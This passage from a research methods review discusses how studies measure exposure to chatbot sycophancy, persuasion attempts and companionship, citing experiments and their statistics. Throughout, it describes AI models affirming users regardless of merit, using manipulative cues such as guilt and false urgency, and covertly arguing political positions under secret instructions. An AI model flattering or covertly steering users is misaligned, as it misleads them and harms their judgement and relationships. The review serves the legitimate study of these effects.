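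Ratings taken just before and after a chat are less of a burden and are closer in time to the exposure. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings during the chat itself. Three times a day for a week, a row of emojis appeared after five minutes of conversation with a companion chatbot, and the 102 participants answered all 2,142 prompts. People who had started out lonely, anxious or depressed felt some relief while chatting, but their emotions fluctuated more after they stopped, and in some groups depressive symptoms worsened. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have felt without it. Any before-and-after rating has a related weakness, because if people open a chat when they feel worst, their mood will often improve over the next hour anyway.

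Asking users how they feel can also change the answer. Carlier and colleagues warn that thinking about emotions many times a day may alter them, and a user who has just rated his mood 2 out of 10 may be more likely to tell the chatbot about it. Researchers could measure the effect of asking by showing the opening question before a random half of chats and comparing what people write with and without it.

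### When the dose is a pairing

Some hypotheses are about a combination of emotional state and content, for example that affirmation does harm when the user is distressed. Suppose two women each have three bad evenings in a week and each receive 12 affirming replies, one only on her bad evenings and the other only on her good ones. Their weekly totals for distress and affirmation are identical, so researchers have to record mood for each conversation to see the difference.

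They can then test whether the pairing matters:

outcome = a + b × affirmation + c × distress + d × (affirmation × distress)

Here affirmation is the number of affirming replies in a conversation, and distress is 1 if the user was distressed at the start and 0 if not. The effect of one affirming reply is b for a calm user and b + d for a distressed one. If d is close to zero, affirmation has about the same effect on both, and the dose is the number of affirming replies. If b is close to zero and d is not, affirmation affects only distressed users, and it makes sense to define the dose as the number of affirming replies received while distressed. Researchers who start with that definition assume that b is zero without testing it.

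Recording the user's emotional state separately from the dose is therefore the better default, because researchers can combine the two later but can't separate a combined score. They should measure distress before the assistant's first reply, and preferably randomise how affirming the assistant is. Otherwise d may reflect other differences between the chats people have on bad evenings and on good ones.

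## How should the model's agreement with the user be counted?

To count the affirming replies in a conversation, researchers need a rule for which replies affirm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of sycophancy have used very different rules. All four rules they list could apply to the sister's hour with the assistant.

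| What researchers count | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a false claim | The sister says her brother owes her £54 for eight weeks at £7, and the assistant confirms the sum |
| Siding with the user in a conflict | It tells her she was right to hang up on him |
| Affirming an opinion | It agrees that older sisters do most of the work in a family |
| Leaving a framing unquestioned | She asks how to make him admit he is jealous, and it suggests ways without asking whether he is |

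The first kind is the easiest to code. Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations for reality distortion, which is a severe version of this kind. The last kind is the hardest to code, because the coder has to notice something the assistant left out.

A reply can also affirm a user while contradicting what they said. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". A coder looking for agreement with the user's statement would mark this as disagreement. Cheng and colleagues count it as social sycophancy, their term for affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image.

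### When the user is right

If a user's brother did behave badly, an assistant that says so is correct. Sycophancy means affirming people whether or not they merit it, so one deserved agreement is not evidence of it. *SycEval*, which Iyer (2025) describes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, tested three chatbots on mathematics and medicine. It separates "progressive" cases, in which the chatbot gives in to a user who is right, from "regressive" ones, in which the user is wrong. The headline rate of 58% includes both, so it overstates how often the chatbots agreed when they shouldn't have.

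On questions of fact, the model's agreement can be judged against the correct answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the model's answer. The rate was about a third for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

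Whether the sister should have hung up is a matter of judgment, and for disputes like this Cheng and colleagues used public opinion as the standard. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases on average. The result held up when paid crowdworkers judged the posts instead. Still, a consensus of strangers who have heard one side of a quarrel is a weaker standard than an answer that can be checked, such as the sum of eight sevens.

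Another approach is to check whether the assistant is consistent. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used pairs of scenarios that describe the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often a model cleared both narrators. If an assistant blames the brother when the sister tells the story, and blames the sister when the brother tells it with the same facts, its verdict depends on who is asking. Researchers can establish this without knowing who was right. However, the test measures a model's tendency, so it can't identify which of the 12 replies that blamed the brother were unwarranted.

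For judging individual replies, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions: the user gave a cue, the reply shifted towards it, and the reply was worse as a result. Three annotators applied these to 48 interactions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on whether the reply was worse and 0.64 on whether it had shifted, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. Two of the annotators had helped write the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

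Researchers would do better to record separately whether the model agreed with the user and whether its agreement was warranted, allowing "can't tell" for the second. Some effects may not depend on whether the agreement was warranted. For example, a woman in a dispute with her brother could become less willing to call him after hearing that she is right, even if she is.

### Count or share

The annotators' trouble with cues matters because an assistant can agree only when the user has voiced a view, a plan or a judgement. A request for a recipe, for example, contains nothing to agree with. In the sister's conversation, 12 of the 40 replies (30%) blamed her brother. But if she criticised him in only 15 messages, and all 12 replies were responses to those, the assistant agreed in 80% of the cases where it could.

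The invented figures below cover a month for two other users.

| | Opportunities to agree | Agreements | Share | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| Second user | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 |

The first user had the larger dose if we count agreements, but the second did if we measure agreement as a share. Which measure to use depends on how agreement is thought to cause harm. If every "you're right" adds a little to a person's conviction, the count is the dose, and the first user received nearly three times as much. If the harm comes from getting used to an adviser who almost always agrees, so that friends seem difficult by comparison, the share fits better. A third theory is that objections protect people from their own mistakes. Researchers would then record how many of the 80 and the 5 were objections, which is close to what Anthropic's pushback label is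 meant to capture.

The share of opportunities in which the model agrees with the user doesn't rise just because someone uses the assistant more, so researchers can test it alongside minutes or messages. But the share doesn't show how many times the model agreed, since one agreement in one opportunity and 500 in 500 both come to 100%. If a study publishes the number of agreements and opportunities for each user, readers can use either the count or the share.

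Published agreement shares often have different denominators. Cheng and colleagues count only the replies that explicitly affirm or reject the user's action, and report the share that affirm it. They put 3,027 general advice questions to each model, but the median denominator was 885, so for a typical model more than two-thirds of the replies were left out. Human answers to these questions endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". This appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If 60 of the first user's 80 other replies were neutral, leaving them out would raise her share from 60% to 86%, almost level with the second user's.

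### Effects of a single conversation

Cheng and colleagues also tested how affirmation affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

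| Difference on a seven-point scale, endorsed minus disapproved | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' letters to the other person also differed. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsing ones.

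These effects are large for one conversation, but they are differences between people who were told "you were right" and people who were told "you were wrong". Endorsement may have hardened people's positions, disapproval may have softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues did include a control in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, some participants discussed a political issue such as gun control with a chatbot that either validated or challenged their views, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, whereas the challenging one made attitudes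 2.28 points less extreme. A direct comparison of the two chatbots, like the one Cheng and colleagues made, would have shown a difference of about five points in extremity. Readers might have credited all of it to sycophancy, although nearly half came from the challenging chatbot.

In the third of these experiments, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the researchers split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. With facts, the sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did. Without facts, there was no difference in extremity. People's enjoyment, however, depended on validation. A researcher studying polarisation should therefore count one-sided facts, and a researcher studying why people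 come back should count compliments and endorsements.

### Agreement that comes with information

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured agreement by counting the chatbot's arguments for and against the user's leaning. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some chatted with an AI before deciding while others decided without one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

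After chatting with a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who hadn't chatted. Most accounts of sycophancy imply that chatting should have driven them further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that it would. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought them together less, but even it did not push them significantly further apart than no chat.

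Extra agreement had an effect here, in the direction that critics of sycophancy expect. But at ordinary levels, agreement came with facts and some opposing arguments, and choices converged more when the AI voiced a larger share of these. A study that counted only agreements would record a substantial dose and miss the content that moved people in the opposite direction.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so agreement distorts their choices only when it exceeds what they are used to. Consistent with this, weekly AI users converged more than less frequent users. If this explanation is right, 90% agreement would be a larger dose for someone who expected 50% than for someone who expected 90%. It is uncertain whether this extends to family quarrels, where people have more pride at stake than in a portfolio.

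### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer and studied their relationships. They defined sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, and ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between group means, measured in standard deviations.

The first three studies were short. In the first, 228 people attached more importance to emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) when these came from someone close to them than when they came from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and rated the sycophantic one higher on both kinds of support (d = 0.54 and 0.73). In the third, 592 people had similar conversations. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make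 a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each. The topics were possibly unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These topics made unwarranted agreement likely without anyone having to judge each case.

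The sycophantic group showed a smaller gap than the neutral group between their inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask close friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70, d = 0.20). The time they spent with other people did not differ significantly (d = −0.03), so the assistant seems to have changed how people felt about socializing without reducing how much they socialized.

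The evidence is good but modest. The advice gap was one of four primary outcomes, and the other three (feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) showed no significant difference. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although it was preregistered.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Many users may therefore choose a higher dose of agreement outside an experiment.

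Ibrahim and colleagues checked the assigned dose in three ways. They tested the chatbots on benchmarks beforehand, had a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asked participants in the three-week trial how much their assistant had validated and challenged them. All three checks confirmed that the styles differed as intended, but people in the same group could still receive different doses. Twelve conversations could total anywhere from 84 to 240 turns, so one person in the sycophantic group may have read almost three times as many affirming replies as another.

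### What zero dose means

Language models tend to affirm users, so for the neutral assistant in this trial, the researchers had a second model remove any validating language from each reply before the participant saw it. This left impartial advice from several perspectives. Other experiments define zero agreement differently.

| Study | Comparison group | What a participant at zero hears |
|---|---|---|
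| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving replies | That they were wrong |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral assistant | Several perspectives and no verdict |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about cats and dogs | Nothing about the issue |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Nothing |

The effects of 0.19 and 0.20 therefore compare affirmation with impartial advice. They don't show that people who used the sycophantic assistant were worse off than they would have been with no assistant, or with one that disagreed with them.

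An unmodified commercial model would be a poor choice for the zero dose. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark in which users state their views, and without special instructions it agreed with them 71.7% of the time. Instructions to put accuracy first lowered the rate to 54.8%, and instructions to agree raised it to 89.5%. A study that compares a flattering chatbot with the ordinary version therefore compares a high dose with a higher one, and may find little difference for that reason. Zero dose shouldn't be defined as 0% agreement either, because a model that ignored users' views would still agree with some of them by chance.

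Different baselines may explain why two sets of results appear to conflict. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues found large effects when they compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones. The two groups measured different outcomes, so both results can be true, but the pattern is what one would expect if disapproval had caused much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

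### What users notice

All these counts describe the delivered dose. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, measured perception by having 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. On the agreement items, raters judge whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points and questioned the user's assumptions, with the last two scored in reverse. They can do this without knowing whether the user was right, so a chatbot that correctly supports the user would also score high on "uncritical" agreement.

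Those raters were reading other people's conversations. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Yet participants in the three-week trial could tell the styles apart when asked about validation and challenge. People apparently notice that an assistant supports them but don't conclude that it is biased. A survey should therefore ask how often the assistant agreed, because a question about bias could make the highest dose of agreement look like the lowest.

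User approval can't replace either measure. When Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails, participants rated the default and sycophantic versions of the model about equally for respect, trust and satisfaction. The default version had been accurate 59.6% of the time when a user repeatedly pressed a wrong answer, compared with 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

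### Counting in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) coded affirmation message by message in the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The histories contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model scored how well each message matched each of 28 codes, using the three preceding messages as context. Its labels agreed moderately with those of human raters (kappa of 0.57), about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

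Six of the codes cover forms of sycophancy, and at least one of them applied to more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. One code covers positive affirmation of the user's views. Another covers messages that attribute grand significance to the user or the conversation (37.5% of messages), and a third covers messages that summarise what the user has just said (36.3%). A summary shows attention and may precede an objection, so a researcher who wants to measure the dose of agreement should use only the affirmation code.

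The denominator in these figures is every message from the chatbot, including any that answered a question with no opinion in it, so they can't be compared with benchmark rates, where every prompt gives the model a chance to agree. Moore and colleagues also recruited only people who reported harm, so their data can't show whether heavy users who came to no harm received less affirmation. To find out, researchers would need chat histories from both groups, and someone who doesn't know which group each user belongs to would have to mark every opportunity the model had to agree.

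## What counts as a persuasion attempt?

An assistant can agree with what users already think, but it can also steer them towards a belief or action they hadn't proposed. Researchers could count how often it steers them by looking for an instruction to persuade, arguments, particular techniques, or a change in the user's mind. Even simple cases, such as the invented ones below, can count as persuasion attempts under one of these criteria but not another.

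| What happens | Instruction | Arguments | Techniques | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot whose operator told it to promote a tax helps with a recipe and doesn't mention the tax | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same chatbot adds two sentences for the tax to a chat about household bills, and the user is unmoved | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An assistant with no such instruction gives a woman three reasons to ring her brother, and she decides to ring | No | Yes | No | Yes |
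| An assistant with no such instruction tries to make a user feel guilty about logging off, and he logs off | No | No | Yes | No |

### Instructions, arguments and techniques

Experimenters can apply the instruction rule without reading transcripts because they wrote the instruction. But the rule captures only the assigned dose, so the chat about the recipe counts as a persuasion attempt. The rule also misses persuasion that nobody requested. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested for this with simulated users who doubted a claim, and found that a small open model sometimes argued for the claim without any instruction to persuade.

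*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a persuasion attempt by its text, as content "with the apparent goal" of influencing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. Three researchers who applied this definition agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.57. Kappa was 0.76 on clearly harmful topics but only 0.15 on harmless facts, perhaps because an explanation of why something is true can look like either teaching or persuasion. The strength of an attempt was even harder to grade. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a given level from 1 to 100, a second model identified the intended level no more often than chance.

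The techniques rule is narrower. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that circumvents a person's reasoning, and looks for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. In experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Gemini 3 Pro advocated a position on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a cue when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only a hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy views.

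Counting cues makes sense if manipulation is wrong in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues argue. But in a study of opinion change, counting cues could make one group's dose look more than three times another's even though the two were persuaded about equally.

### Why a change of mind can't define exposure

Suppose 100 people read the same argument and 20 of them change their minds. If only people who change their minds count as exposed, the argument has a 100% success rate by definition, whatever the data. Researchers couldn't draw a dose-response curve, because nobody could receive a dose without responding to it. Some of the 20 might also have changed their minds without reading the argument, and although a control group can show how many, it can't identify them.

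The change-of-mind rule would also leave failed attempts out of the record. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The AI made people less confident in their views but showed no sign of strengthening them. Under the rule, the people whose views the AI failed to strengthen would count as unexposed.

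Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator may need to show harm before acting, but a researcher studying whether a practice is harmful has to identify the practice independently of its results.

### Advice on request and one-sided information

Even if the woman in the table asked whether she should ring her brother, the three reasons she received fit the definition Kowal and colleagues use, because they were meant to influence what she did. Leaving out requested advice would exclude some of the content most likely to affect people, since someone who asks is at least willing to listen. But an answer to her question differs from an opinion the assistant slipped into a chat about something else. Researchers can count both and record whether the user asked.

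Information can also favour one side when nobody intended it to. An assistant that lists five benefits of a supplement and none of its side effects has made a case for it. A coder can't observe intent but can count the points on each side, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with arguments for and against a user's leaning. An uneven count doesn't prove bias, because the evidence may be uneven too.

A control group can also receive one-sided information. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to a chatbot. Under the arguments rule, these people received a dose, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. On the health topics, people who talked to a model given only a hidden goal were less likely than the card readers to become surer of their initial preference.

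### Claims per conversation

The arguments rule also needs a unit, because a reply may contain one point or a dozen. The best-tested candidate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers varied the model's size, its extra training for persuasion, whether it was given information about the participant, and which of eight strategies it followed.

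Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Fitting the argument to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6.

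The researchers then had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from more than 91,000 conversations, which yielded 466,769 claims. On a test set of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, better than most measures in this field. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write longer replies or sound more certain.

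A later set of experiments came closer to isolating the amount of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had trained or worked as persuaders, over 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

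Debaters who practised against the AI were still 4.1 points behind it. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies from about 294 words to 55. This cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and inaccurate claims seemed to work as well as accurate ones. A researcher who wants to predict opinion change should therefore count all claims, true or false, and record their accuracy separately.

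The two sets of experiments also suggest that the dose-response curve flattens. Making 25 fewer claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier experiments, where conversations contained far fewer claims. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed and the slower AI also gave people more time to think. Claims may also be a better unit of dose for opinions than for actions. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

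### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a model instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks.

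In the covert group of 1,422, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, money or taxes. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

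| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Median words per conversation in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in the feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

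The covert effect on attitudes was statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test, but the shift of one percentage point was not significant, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

The transcripts contain little covert persuasion. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of them. Four in ten people never saw a mention. Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments for the assigned side. Excluding those, only 44% of the group saw at least one attempt before the final survey opened, and the average was 1.2 attempts per person.

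After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen a mention, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Exposure would have been even lower without these changes. It was also easier to get the assistant to argue for basic income than against it, although the two sets of instructions differed only in which side they took. Users in the group it was meant to persuade in favor averaged 3.0 conversations with a mention, compared with 1.8 in the group it was meant to persuade against. A study that recorded only "eight weeks with a persuasive assistant" would have assigned all these users the same dose.

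### Few contacts, weak content or covertness

The rarity of persuasion attempts does not fully explain why the average effect was smaller than in the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did encounter an attempt by dividing the average effect by the share of people whom the assignment exposed to one. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the 0.36 for the overt conversation.

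Weaker content probably explains much of the rest. People who encountered any attempts encountered about 2.7 on average. At 54 words each, that is roughly 150 words spread over weeks, compared with 212 in one sitting. This comparison understates how much less persuasive text the covert assistant delivered, because it counts only sentences that name basic income, and a sustained argument contains many that don't.

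The covert effects also had time to fade before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect immediately. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If persuasion were proportional to words and people kept 40% of it, 150 words would produce an effect of about 0.10, which is within the margin of error around 0.068 (0 to 0.136). By this rough calculation, a small dose and some forgetting could account for most of the gap.

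Velez and colleagues also report a finding that seems to count against a dose effect. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get. The third of people with the most predicted openings encountered 1.87 attempts on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, yet the covert effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. But the test was weak because the overall effect was so small. If each attempt had the same effect, people one standard deviation higher in predicted openings should have moved only about 0.014 further. The estimate was −0.003, with a margin of error of about ±0.04.

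Covertness itself is the least likely explanation for the covert chatbot's smaller effect. Participants recognised the overt chatbot as persuasive far more often, yet it changed their attitudes much more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by about seven points, so secrecy should make persuasion more effective. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues also secretly instructed an assistant to defend social media, but there they paid participants to bring up the subject. That assistant shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than a balanced assistant did, about five times the covert effect on basic income.

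Covertness still limited the dose indirectly, because an assistant that must avoid suspicion can't raise a topic often or argue for long. Even this restrained version made people slightly less willing to keep using the assistant. A company that cared less about detection could deliver a larger dose, but the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have.

### Counting attempts in ordinary use

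The same experiment shows that a classifier can count persuasion attempts in everyday chats when researchers know the topic in advance. Among the 1,738 people with the ordinary assistant, it flagged only about 16 of roughly 110,000 conversations as containing arguments for the side it was set to detect. Even if all 16 were errors, the false-alarm rate would be very low. This result doesn't show how many real attempts the classifier missed.

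There is less evidence for conversations without a known topic. For *AI Watchdog* (2026), two people checked 150 turns for manipulative patterns and agreed well (kappa of 0.78), but the conversation was scripted to contain clear examples. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score manipulation in real participants' chats from an experiment. They gave the same score to only 35% of 17 conversations, although their scores tended to rise and fall together (alpha of 0.61). In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, a model and one researcher agreed 91% of the time on whether a rhetorical technique was present, but much less consistently on which way some techniques pushed the user. None of these tests used conversations that people had started for their own purposes.

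Researchers who want to count attempts in ordinary logs should pick a topic first, and they will need a great many conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

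## Can the assistant's role in a person's life be treated as a dose?

A count of arguments or affirming replies gives each one the same weight, though readers may weigh them differently. The sentence "you should stop ringing him" may mean little to the sister if it comes from a program she uses to check her spelling. It may mean more from an adviser she has consulted about her family for months, and more still from a chatbot she calls her partner. The delivered dose is the same in all three cases, but the assistant's role would change how much of it she absorbs.

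Who people think they are talking to seems to matter. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI's advantage over humans in building closeness appeared only when the AI was labelled as human. But the experiment compared human and AI labels, so it didn't test the effect of seeing an AI as a tool or as a friend.

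### Asking people what the assistant is to them

The type of product is a poor guide to its role in a user's life. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum about AI partners. Of these posts, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, and only 1.6% mentioned one with Replika, an app built for companionship. Some of the gap exists because Replika users have their own forum. Researchers therefore have to ask users about the role or infer it from what they write.

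The quickest way to measure the assistant's role is to have people choose one answer. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) asked Chinese users whether they saw AI as a tool, an assistant, a confidant, a friend, a romantic partner or a family member. Someone who both drafts reports with it and confides in it has to leave out one of those uses. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (2026) avoids this by measuring emotional support, companionship, information and practical help separately, so one person can score high on all four.

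Measuring practical and social uses separately is better than forcing a choice between "tool" and "companion", because the two uses often go together and a forced choice would hide the overlap. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, and sorted them into five groups by how they related to it. The group that felt closest to its AI was also the most motivated by usefulness, scoring 6.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 in the most detached group.

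Role labels are also a weak indicator of how deep a relationship is. In the most detached group, 28% described the AI as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, even though the group as a whole reported no overlap between the AI and themselves. In the closest group, 65% used such labels. Both groups were small, with about 39 and 30 people respectively.

### Three measures of companionship

The largest comparison of these methods comes from a study of Character.AI users, who chat with invented characters such as mentors, romantic partners and figures from fiction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also shared chat histories, which contained 464,687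 messages in 4,664 sessions.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways. Participants chose their main purpose for using chatbots from a list and described their relationship with chatbots in a few keywords. For participants who shared their chats, the researchers also calculated the proportion of sessions that a language model classified as companionship. They measured well-being as the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

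| Measure of companionship | Who counts | Association with well-being | Change in that association with more intense use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 11.8% | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Keywords | 51.0% | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Shared chats | 92.9% had at least one such session | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) |

Among people who chose another main purpose, 46.8% still described the relationship in terms of companionship. These percentages work out to about 110 people who counted as companionship users on both of the first two measures, 531 on neither, and 490 on only one. The two measures therefore agreed for 57% of people, with a kappa of about 0.15, which is barely better than chance.

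Coding errors can't explain much of this, because three people checked the model's coding of 50 descriptions and agreed with it 92% of the time. The two questions are about different things, since someone can use a chatbot mainly for fun and still think of it as a friend. The wording may also have contributed. The keyword question included "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, so some participants may have copied "friend".

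The chat measure has a different problem, because the chatbot's role in a story may not be its role in the user's life. One conversation in the supplement is a romance between a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companionship can be part of a story. The 92.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 47.8% of people whose main purpose was not companionship had any companionship session. Both figures could be true of the people who shared chats only if most of them had chosen companionship as their main purpose.

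### A scale that mixes use with attachment

Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with seven questions adapted from a scale for Facebook. Two cover behaviour, asking how much time the user spends on Character.AI each day and how many chatbots the user feels at ease discussing private matters with. The other five ask how far users agree that chatbots are part of their everyday activity, that chatbots are part of their daily routine, that they are proud to tell people they use chatbots, that they feel out of touch without chatbots, and that they would be sorry to lose them.

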